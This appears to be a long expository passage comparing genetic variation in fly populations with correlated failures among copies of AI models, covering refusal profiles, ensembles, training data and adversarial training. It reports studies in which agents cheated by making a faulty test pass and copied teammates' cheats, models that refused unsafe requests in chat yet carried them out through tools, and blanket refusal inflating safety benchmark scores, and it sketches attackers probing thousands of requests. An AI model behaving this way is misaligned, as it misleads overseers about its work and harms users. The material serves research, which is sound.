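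All 150 models answered the same set of prompts, 20 times per prompt. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates across prompts for pairs of models. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, which removes most of the effect of within-model variation.

| What the two models share | Average correlation of their refusal profiles |
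|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The data recipe but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only the data recipe raised it by 0.032. Sharing a run had the larger effect in all 25 recipes. Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe, although the recipe mattered more for how often it failed overall.

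The random seed does not determine the trained model in the way a genotype helps determine a fly's wing. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other, not much higher than the correlation between runs with different seeds. Graphics processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, and over a long training run the tiny differences this causes are apparently enough to produce a different model. Two developers who used the same data, code and seed could still get models that fail on different prompts.

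A correlation of 0.811 also means that separate runs largely agreed. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones might agree more. Fehlauer and colleagues saw signs of this, but only in models with up to 410 million weights. The earlier divergence between seeds began when the models stopped relying only on how common each word is and started to use context. Every model was still getting better at predicting text then, but they were improving in different ways.

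Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested much larger models. They combined the predictions of two or more models into a pooled prediction and compared losses. Let L̄ be the models' average loss, L_pool the loss of the pooled prediction, and E the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

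The first bracket is zero if the models agree, because pooling identical predictions changes nothing, and it grows as they disagree more. The second bracket is the error that pooling cannot remove, mostly because the models share it.

Both parts shrank as models grew, but disagreement shrank more slowly. In one family of models trained from separate seeds, disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−0.162) and shared error in proportion to N^(−0.240), where N is the number of weights. At these rates, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31 percent and shared error by 42 percent. Halving the disagreement requires a model about 70 times as large. Only the figure for shared error depends on the estimate of E, which is uncertain.

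Larger models therefore converge across seeds, but so slowly that differences between runs make up a growing share of the remaining error. Runs also disagreed more on specialized material, such as music notation, chess games and formal proofs, than on ordinary web text, though disagreement on both shrank with model size. These results concern next-token prediction and do not establish that refusals or goals converge at the same rate.

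### Copies that fail together

Variation helps protect a population, since a condition that harms some genotypes may spare others, as the heat shock spared most of Waddington's flies. Copies of one model have much less of this protection.

Suppose N copies of one model each receive the same request, and they answer independently of one another. Before training, the variance of the share that will refuse is

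B + W/N.

Deploying many copies of one model averages out the randomness within the model, but not the randomness of the training run. For a million copies, W/N is practically zero, but B is unchanged. Under the divided recipe, either about 900,000 copies will refuse or about 100,000 will. If every copy came from its own training run, the variance would be (B + W)/N, and about 500,000 would refuse. Under the uniform recipe, about 500,000 refuse whether the copies share a training run or not.

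Another way to express this is to ask how many independent individuals the copies are worth. If N errors have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent errors. However large N becomes, N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. Under the divided recipe, the correlation between two copies' answers, judged before training, is B/(B + W) = 0.64. A million copies are then worth about 1.6 independently trained models.

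Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The copies bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors correlated at about 0.70 across questions, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single copy.

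Part of the cause was preference training, which makes a model's answers more predictable by teaching it to favor those that people or other models have rated highly. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of another model before and after this training. The correlation between copies' mistakes rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion.

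Using models from different developers helps only partly. In the same experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

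Such figures do not prove that the models share hidden flaws, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models err independently on each question, with a probability of 10 percent if it is easy and 90 percent if it is hard. Each model is wrong half the time. If their errors did not depend on difficulty, both would be wrong on 25 percent of the questions. Here both are wrong on 41 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.64. The arithmetic is the same as for the divided recipe, with questions in place of runs.

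Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. However, the only measure of difficulty in such data is how many models get a question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the analysis counts the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

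Their objection matters for explaining the correlations, but less for judging the risk. If every copy fails on the same request, the difficulty of the request doesn't make users any better off. The causes matter when a developer wants to prevent the failures, since a new training run can only help if some runs would produce a model that handles the request.

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. If three versions each fail on 10 percent of inputs independently, the majority fails on 2.8 percent, but if they all fail on the same inputs, it fails on 10 percent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar backgrounds tend to misread a specification in the same way.

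Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the test with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved 24 percent of the possible improvement.

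The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on typical inputs. This is partly because the measure grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. Still, if unusual inputs mainly brought out individual differences, the programs should have failed more independently on them, and there is no sign here that they did.

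It is unclear whether better models will hedge better or worse. Nogueira and colleagues compared which tests models' programs failed, and found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues instead compared which wrong answers models picked, and found more agreement among accurate models.

### Adapting without a population

A fly population can adapt to lasting heat through selection on revealed genetic variation. Selection can't adapt a deployed model this way because its copies all have the same weights. Only some copies will encounter the new conditions, and replacing those that fail with those that succeed has no effect. The weights change only if someone retrains the model.

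Developers can do the selection themselves by training several models, testing them in the new conditions and deploying the best. Under the divided recipe, there is a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one of five runs produces a model that refuses 90 percent of the time. This approach is expensive, and it works only for conditions developers have thought to test. Choosing a model based on familiar inputs would leave the hidden differences to chance, as with Ginjala and colleagues' speech recognizers.

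Variation within a model can also contribute to retraining. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several answers from one model and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. This can reinforce refusals of a harmful request only if the model already refuses it sometimes. The within-model term W is therefore more like the variation that selection acts on in a population than B is.

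### Ensembles

An ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose outputs the developer combines, restores some of the advantages of a population. Its members can correct one another's individual errors but not the errors they share, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models. Disagreement between members can also warn of a mistake, unless they all make the same one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in larger models, this disagreement was a better guide to poor predictions than the uncertainty a single model expressed.

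Five members take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. When trained with the same amount of computing, a single larger model usually predicted ordinary text better than the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, though its lead generally narrowed as models grew. On the specialized material, where members disagreed more, some ensembles did better than the larger model.

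Ensembles look more attractive when developers run short of text before computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with a fixed amount of text, an ensemble can reach a lower loss than a single model of any size trained with the same method. The researchers also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit. This saves most of the computing power needed to run the ensemble, but it also replaces the population with one individual. Copies of that model share its mistakes, so those mistakes no longer show up as disagreement.

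A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way and then continue from there several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much disagreement this sacrifices compared with fully separate runs. If the shared part makes up a fraction s of the training, the share lost is roughly

0.857 × s^0.445.

Models that separate halfway through training lose about 63 percent of the disagreement, and models that separate for the last tenth lose about 82 percent. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that models with a common pretraining run have nearly identical refusal profiles. A company that builds several products on one pretrained model may therefore have much less variety than one would expect from the number of products. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)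 similarly warns that counting companies or model families may overstate the diversity of systems that combine models from several companies.

### Copies that influence one another

So far, copies of one model have resembled one another only because they share weights. Many now also work in teams and read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions were not to write code that targeted the tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

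In most of the 17 experiments, every agent ran on the same model weights. Only 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

A problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too, so this comparison could exaggerate the influence. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 percent. Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

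Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters was 12 percent after three rounds.

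Influence of this kind breaks the assumption that copies answer independently. If the answers of any two copies have a correlation of c even after training has fixed the weights, the variance of the share that refuses, for a large number of copies, is about

B + cW.

Under the uniform recipe, B is zero, and independent copies would refuse almost exactly half the time overall. With c = 0.4, the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 32 percentage points, so the share of refusals could end up almost anywhere. Variation that would average out among isolated copies can then push a whole group toward or away from refusing. This did not happen among Waddington's flies, because a broken vein in one fly's wing did not damage its neighbor's wing.

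The spread depended on what the agents read, because their weights never changed. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figure was 39 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

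Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents, though they may already have been inclined toward it.

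If a model has been tested only on its own, working in a team of its copies can be an unfamiliar condition. Vaid recommends that safety tests let agents see one another's graded work. Such a test can reveal a tendency that all the copies share, even if the copies are identical.

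## Training data chosen by designers

A developer who expects copies of a model to work in teams can add examples of teamwork to the training data before anyone uses the model. Natural selection, by contrast, acts only under conditions that occur, and the influence of each condition depends on how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

### How often a condition must occur

Take a gene variant that does nothing in ordinary conditions but lowers its bearer's fitness by a fraction s in some unusual condition. If a fraction p of individuals meets that condition in each generation, the variant's average cost is p·s. Genetic drift swamps average costs below about 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. Selection therefore has a noticeable effect on the variant only if

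p·s > 1/(2Nₑ).

With Nₑ = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the condition has to affect at least one individual in 200. If the variant is fatal in that condition (s = 1), one in 20,000 is enough.

The threshold is gradual. A new harmful variant's chance of spreading to the whole population, relative to a harmless one's, is X/(eˣ − 1), with X = 4Nₑps if each copy of the variant lowers fitness by s. In the example with s = 0.01, the relative chance is 81 percent if the condition affects one individual in 1,000, 31 percent at one in 200, and 0.3 percent at one in 50. The exact threshold is also a matter of convention. The review *Molecular Population Genetics* puts it at Nₑs = 1, which would raise the required frequency to one in 100.

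Multiplying p by s is an approximation, because it ignores when the harm occurs. Song and Zhang (2023), in *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift*, simulated a mutation that was slightly useful until 99 percent of the population carried it and quite harmful from then on. The mutation took over even though its average fitness was lower than that of the original version, because selection has little effect on a variant that nearly everyone carries.

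Real genomes show the expected pattern, though weakly. Genes that are active late in life affect fewer individuals because many have died by then. According to *Molecular evolution and the decline of purifying selection with age*, these genes carry more variants that alter proteins, but the age at which a gene is active explains at most 6 percent of the differences between genes.

Genes that also serve common conditions are better protected. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modeled a trait that contributes a share r to a rarely needed form of the organism and 1 − r to the usual one. The strength of selection on the trait is then

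S = σ · (p r² + (1 − r)²) / (1 + p),

where σ is the strength of stabilizing selection on each form. If one individual in 100 needs the rare form, S is about 0.01σ for a trait that serves only that form and 0.25σ for a trait that serves both equally. Ordinary life thus keeps the shared trait in order 25 times as strongly. But in simulations where r could evolve too, the two forms came to depend on separate traits, and the rare one decayed faster.

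Designers face no such threshold. If L_c is the average loss in condition c, training minimizes

L(w) = Σ_c q_c L_c(w),

and the designer chooses the shares q_c. A condition that comes up once in a million uses can supply 5 percent of the training examples, if necessary from a simulator. Recall the weight that mattered in only one example out of a thousand, so that 61 percent of its error remained after 5,000 steps. If the designer raises the share to one in 20, less than 1 percent remains after 1,000 steps. Rare conditions slow gradient descent down, but no drift cancels its progress.

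### Several training domains

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, was an early test of how far varied training data help. In its tasks, the conditions of use differ from the training conditions for ordinary reasons. For example, a model has to find tumors in tissue slides from a new hospital or identify animals in photographs from new camera traps. The training data usually came from many such sources, or domains. For most datasets, the researchers also set aside a validation set from other domains and used it to decide when to stop training.

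Scores varied between separate runs only slightly more on new domains than on familiar ones, which suggests that underspecification was not the main problem. If it were, the runs should have scored alike on familiar domains and differently on new ones. Koh and colleagues report that the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 percent out-of-distribution and 2.0 percent in-distribution, though the values in their results table average about 2.2 and 2.1, an even smaller difference. These averages omit two datasets in which the out-of-distribution score came from a small subgroup and was bound to vary more. By comparison, the spread between D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers grew 24-fold on pixelated photographs.

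Koh and colleagues suggest that the varied domains and the validation set may explain the difference. This is plausible, and in the speech experiments more varied recordings also weakened the seed's influence on fairness. But Koh and colleagues did not retrain the models on a single domain for comparison, and some of their standard deviations come from only three runs. Their runs also differed by about 2 points on familiar data, while D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers scored almost equally on ordinary photographs. The same spread on unfamiliar data would therefore be a smaller increase, relative to familiar data, for Koh and colleagues' models.

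The models did worse in unfamiliar conditions even when separate runs agreed. Accuracy on tumor slides fell from 93.2 percent at familiar hospitals to 70.3 percent at a new one, and the score for animal photographs fell from 47.0 to 31.0, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points between runs. These are mostly structural failures. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out several with small ones, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

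Adding the missing condition to the training data improved performance on one task, which was to find heads of wheat in photographs. Models trained on European fields and tested on North American ones scored 49.6 percent. When the researchers included some images from the test regions in the training data, the score rose to 63.3 percent, so the new fields had not been too difficult for this kind of model. Two training methods that penalize a network for treating domains differently brought no comparable gain on most of the datasets tested.

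### Web-scale data

Developers now train large models on so much of the web that they rarely have to add conditions one at a time. The best-studied case is CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP recognized objects in drawings and paintings far better than earlier classifiers, which had learned mostly from photographs. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang and colleagues found that robustness changed substantially only when they changed where the training images came from. They ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the loss function as explanations.

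Such data might help because its variety teaches a model what a dog looks like in any style, or simply because it contains so many drawings of dogs that a test with drawings is no longer out-of-distribution. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and applied it to 200 million web images, at least 8 percent of which were renditions. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million photographs alone.

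On photographs, these models did as well as models trained on an equally large random sample of the web. On most tests with renditions, they were only about 0.4 times as accurate as those models, and this ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, average accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8 to 40.8 percent, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than a percentage point. Most of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions thus came from training on renditions. In an earlier paper, the same group had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but about 11 million renditions had remained in the training data.

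Familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on similarly sized datasets whose mix of styles they controlled exactly, then tested the models on sketches of a fixed group of objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches (percent) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
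| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the list of possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on that list | 36.9 |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3 |

Training on other styles alone brought the models more than 40 percent of the way from the lowest result to the highest, although they had never trained on a sketch from the collection. Varied training therefore does produce some general ability, but it failed with very rough doodles, which shared few features with the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the models generalized where they processed different styles through the same intermediate features. This resembles Wang and DuBose's result about genes, since in both cases training or selection in common conditions maintains whatever those conditions share with the rare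 one.

Adding sketches of the wrong objects made the models slightly worse, as the third row of the table shows. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to treat any sketch as one of the objects they had already seen in sketches. Sketches of objects that were not possible answers could not mislead the models in this way, and adding them helped. A designer who includes only part of a new condition can therefore create a misleading cue.

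Testing a model on data published after its release does not remove the advantage of having trained on similar data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on figures published after every model's release. Pretrained networks did best in five of seven groups of data. Their largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where their error was 28 percent below that of the best classical method. Such visits make up most of the training data for TimesFM, one of the model families. On the Wikipedia series, TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places better than a rival family, compared with only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The evidence is correlational because the families also differ in other ways, but both forecast the same series, so easier series cannot explain the result.

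A designer also cannot rely on a single unfamiliar test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on a few examples of one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets. One group of models with 30 billion weights averaged 86.0 percent on one dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing would give 50. Models that do better on familiar data tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers subtracted the score that accuracy on familiar data would predict. After this adjustment, doing unexpectedly well on one test went with doing well on a second test in some models and badly in others.

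### When extra weight stops working

New examples of a rare condition can be expensive to collect, so designers often give more weight to the ones they have. Training then minimizes Σ vᵢℓᵢ, where vᵢ is the weight of example i and ℓᵢ is its loss. This works when a network has to compromise between examples. Suppose a model must give the same answer, w, to 100 examples. The right answer is 2 for the 99 common examples and 0 for the rare one. With equal weights, the total squared error is lowest at w = 1.98. If the designer gives the rare example a weight of 99, the best answer moves to w = 1.

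A network large enough to fit every example doesn't have to trade error on one for error on another. Once every ℓᵢ is zero, the sum is zero however the examples are weighted. Suppose we add one photograph of a cow on a beach with a lifeguard tower to the earlier photographs of cows on grass. The inputs measure grass, cow-like shape and tower, so the photographs become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the correct output for both is 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends with the weights 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. Both training photographs get 2, but a new cow on an empty beach gets only 1.33, because part of the first beach photograph's score came from the tower.

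Counting the beach photograph a thousand times changes how quickly each error disappears, but not where the weights end up. Different photographs do change it. With K beach photographs, each containing a different irrelevant object, the output for a cow on an empty beach is

2(K + 1)/(K + 2),

which is 1.83 for ten photographs and 1.98 for a hundred. Extra weight on an example can't supply the information that the tower is irrelevant.

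Deep classifiers are more complicated, and their usual loss never reaches zero. But Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that the effect of weighting examples faded in deep networks as training went on, and that weight decay restored some of it. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that methods that emphasize small groups needed strong weight decay or early stopping to maintain accuracy on those groups in large networks. Both remedies keep the network from fitting every training example, so it must again trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. Another remedy is to discard some of the common examples, which makes it harder for the network to rely on the common pattern and memorize the exceptions.

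The results from WILDS show both the value and the limits of this approach. One dataset consists of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or harmless, grouped by the demographic identities they mention. Ordinary training reached 92.2 percent accuracy on average but only 56.0 percent on the worst group. A method that gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0 percent. Two other methods reached about 66 percent, a gain that Koh and colleagues attribute to sampling minority comments more often. On the other nine datasets, extra weight on the worst group did not help. Most of those tests involved new domains, such as hospitals absent from the training data, and reweighting existing examples cannot add data from them.

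Language models are less prone to the problem during pretraining. Text is partly unpredictable, so their loss stays well above zero unless they memorize it, and the proportions of the mixture continue to matter. Researchers have not settled how to choose those proportions, and their results are hard to compare. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, notes that some studies test a mixture on the domains it contains, some on a few of them, and others on domains it lacks.

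### Organisms also evolved in varied conditions

One could object that the contrast with organisms is too sharp. No species has lived in an unchanging environment, so evolution has also had varied training data. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules under goals that kept changing but always combined the same few subgoals. The populations then adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals.

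Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, examined when this happens. They simulated networks of genes that regulate one another. The final pattern of gene activity represented an insect-like body with four parts, each with two working versions, so there were 16 sensible bodies. Selection favored three of them in turn. Afterwards, the researchers started development from random gene activity and recorded which bodies the evolved network produced.

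The result depended on how often the environment switched. If it switched every couple of generations, the network produced one compromise body that matched none of the three targets. If it switched only after millions of generations, the network produced just the first target, or the first two. At intervals of around 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and, less often, three sensible bodies that selection had never favored.

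As evolution continued, the network fitted the three targets more closely and lost some of this flexibility, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Random noise in the targets made the unselected bodies more common, but only delayed the overfitting. A fitness penalty on strong connections, which has the same form as weight decay, prevented it. A penalty that favored few connections worked best, and the network then produced all 16 bodies. If that penalty was too high, the network learned nothing.

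The objection is therefore partly right, because varied conditions can prepare organisms for some conditions they have never met. This weakens any argument that novelty must produce chaos. But every new body in the simulation combined familiar parts, much as a sketch of a dog does for a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. The programmers also chose environments with a common structure and looked for a suitable rate of change. In nature, nothing adjusts the rate of change to suit the organism, and conditions below the threshold for p·s have hardly any lasting effect.

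The simulation is also of little use for studying hidden variation between individuals, because Kouvaris and colleagues represented the whole population by one genotype, which changed whenever a mutation improved it. Their model is therefore more like a single training run than a population of flies.

### Who determines the conditions of use

Designers can include only conditions they have thought of or that appear in the data they collect. The conditions a model encounters later depend on other people, and partly on the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a language model can look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when goals, ways of interacting or hidden assumptions change. People who first ask a model short questions may later let it manage their email, where the same words can have different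 consequences.

Attackers deliberately change how often a model receives rare requests. Suppose a model mishandles one request in 10,000, and such requests are scattered at random. A user who makes 100 ordinary requests has about a 1 percent chance of making one that the model mishandles. An attacker who uses a program to try 50,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent, and can then send the successful request repeatedly. That request now makes up most of what the attacker sends, however rare it was in the training data. Parasites exploit rare weaknesses in their hosts in a similar way, but unlike a deployed model, a host population keeps evolving in response.

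A model that acts over many steps also produces some of its own inputs. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of careful drivers, who seldom end up at the edge of the road. A small steering error takes the car toward the edge, where the network has had less training and is more likely to make another error. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading into unfamiliar conditions, about 63 percent of 100-step tasks will reach them. Designers can reduce this problem by letting the model act during training, so that its mistakes become part of the data, but only for the tasks and surroundings they provide.

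For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* compares checking the robustness of such models to monitoring a changing system rather than certifying a fixed one. Developers can add failures found in use to the next round of training, so they still have an advantage over selection even when they did not foresee the problem. A developer can respond to a single report, whereas a rare condition has to recur over many generations before selection responds to it.

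## Deliberate training for robustness

Organisms withstand many disturbances that their ancestors met, partly because buffering evolved and partly as a by-product of how development works. Neither process can be directed at a disturbance that has yet to occur, but a network's designer can list disturbances in advance, look for the most harmful ones and train the network until they do little harm. Such training might remove the hidden differences that the argument from organisms depends on, or only hide them better.

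### Optimizing for the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they are. Worst-case training lowers the loss on the most harmful version of each example. The designer chooses a set Δ of disturbances δ, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small amount, and looks for the weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ],

where E is the average over examples (x, y). The usual reference for this objective is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

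In each training step, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches Δ for the disturbance that raises the loss most. It then holds that disturbance fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights.

One earlier run ended with a weight of 1.6 on grass and 0.4 on cow-like shape. That network outputs the correct value of 2 for a cow on grass, so ordinary training no longer changes its weights. If Δ contains every reduction in the amount of grass, down to none, then removing all the grass does the most harm, because the output falls to 0.4 and the squared error rises to 1.6² = 2.56. The slope of this error with respect to the shape weight is 2 × (0.4 − 2) = −3.2, so a step of size 0.1 raises that weight from 0.4 to 0.72. The grass weight stays the same because the disturbed photograph contains no grass.

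After four such steps, the shape weight is 1.34. A cow on grass now gets 2.94, which is further from 2 than the output without grass. The search therefore picks the undisturbed photograph, and the fifth step lowers both weights. In every run, whatever the starting weights, further corrections of both kinds bring the grass weight toward 0 and the shape weight toward 2. This works because worst-case training, unlike ordinary training, creates photographs in which grass and shape differ.

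In a deep network, the program can't check every disturbance to the input. It usually approximates the worst one by taking a few gradient steps on the input in the direction that increases the loss, so a better search may find a disturbance that increases the loss more.

Data augmentation is a looser version, in which the program randomly crops, rotates or adds noise to the training images and minimizes the average loss over them. If one disturbance in a hundred causes a loss of 10 and the others cause none, the average loss is 0.1, while the maximum is 10. Augmentation therefore gives rare failures much less weight than minimizing the maximum loss would.

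Safety training of language models is looser still. The disturbances are harmful requests and situations that could lead a model to deceive, and developers reward refusals or honest answers. The procedure comes closer to worst-case training when testers search for requests that the current model mishandles and add them to the training data. But testers can't search every harmful request, because nobody can specify the full set.

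### Disturbances outside the chosen set

Suppose the cow network has a third input, for glare, which is 0 in every training photograph and under every disturbance in Δ. Without weight decay, worst-case training leaves the glare input's weight at its starting value, as ordinary training does. Worst-case training can correct only the faults that the chosen disturbances expose.

In early experiments on images, robustness to one disturbance often did not spread to others, even though real networks use the same features for many inputs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a single distortion beat humans at classifying images with that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels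 black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

Training on more kinds of images hardly helped networks handle an unfamiliar kind. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight kinds of images each, leaving uniform noise out of one training set and salt-and-pepper noise out of the other. Both networks did well on all eight kinds they had trained on. On the noise left out of its training, each was right only 11 to 14 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing and over 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

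The human observers had presumably never seen many of these distortions either, yet they handled nearly all of them better than networks trained on ordinary photographs. So a visual system shaped by evolution and experience can be robust to disturbances that were absent from both.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) compared defenses across several types and sizes of disturbance and found that robustness to one can reduce robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that such a trade-off is unavoidable for one simple task. Roughly, one pixel is a strong indicator of the category and many others are weak ones. A network that relies on the strong pixel fails when a small shift of the picture moves that pixel elsewhere, while a network that ignores it must add up the weak ones, and tiny changes to all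 of them together can reverse the sum.

These experiments are several years old, and their networks learned from far fewer images than current networks do. The same question now applies to language models, where the disturbances are new kinds of requests and tasks. Results from 2026 show that robustness sometimes carries over and that the breadth of training matters.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once, while the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them. The agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on the hidden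 benchmark for all ten failures.

The gains did not carry over to other benchmarks when the agents optimized only one. One test targeted prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes. On the benchmark the agents had optimized, the winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9 percent on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison for jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each optimizing a different benchmark. On average, the winning methods barely changed scores on the benchmarks their teams had not optimized.

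Blanket refusal also looked like progress when measured on a single benchmark. On one collection of harmful requests, methods that failed a check on whether they refused harmless requests closed 95.2 percent of the gap, while methods that passed it closed 43.1 percent.

Training on written answers may also fail to affect actions. A language model working as an agent acts through tool calls, which are commands such as sending an email or running a program. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared written answers with tool calls on 2,304 prompts and found that some models refused an unsafe request in writing but carried it out through a tool. In the worst cases, models carried out 66 percent of the requests they refused in chat.

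*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that training three models on written refusals, without any tool calls, reduced their harmful tool use by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points on requests absent from the training data. Each figure comes from a single run, and the same method did not work cleanly on every model.

Safe behavior may be inherently harder to generalize than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained networks to imitate either a teacher that carried out tasks safely or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper suggests this is because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, an agent can safely delete old files from a temporary folder but not from an archive.

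### Training against covert actions

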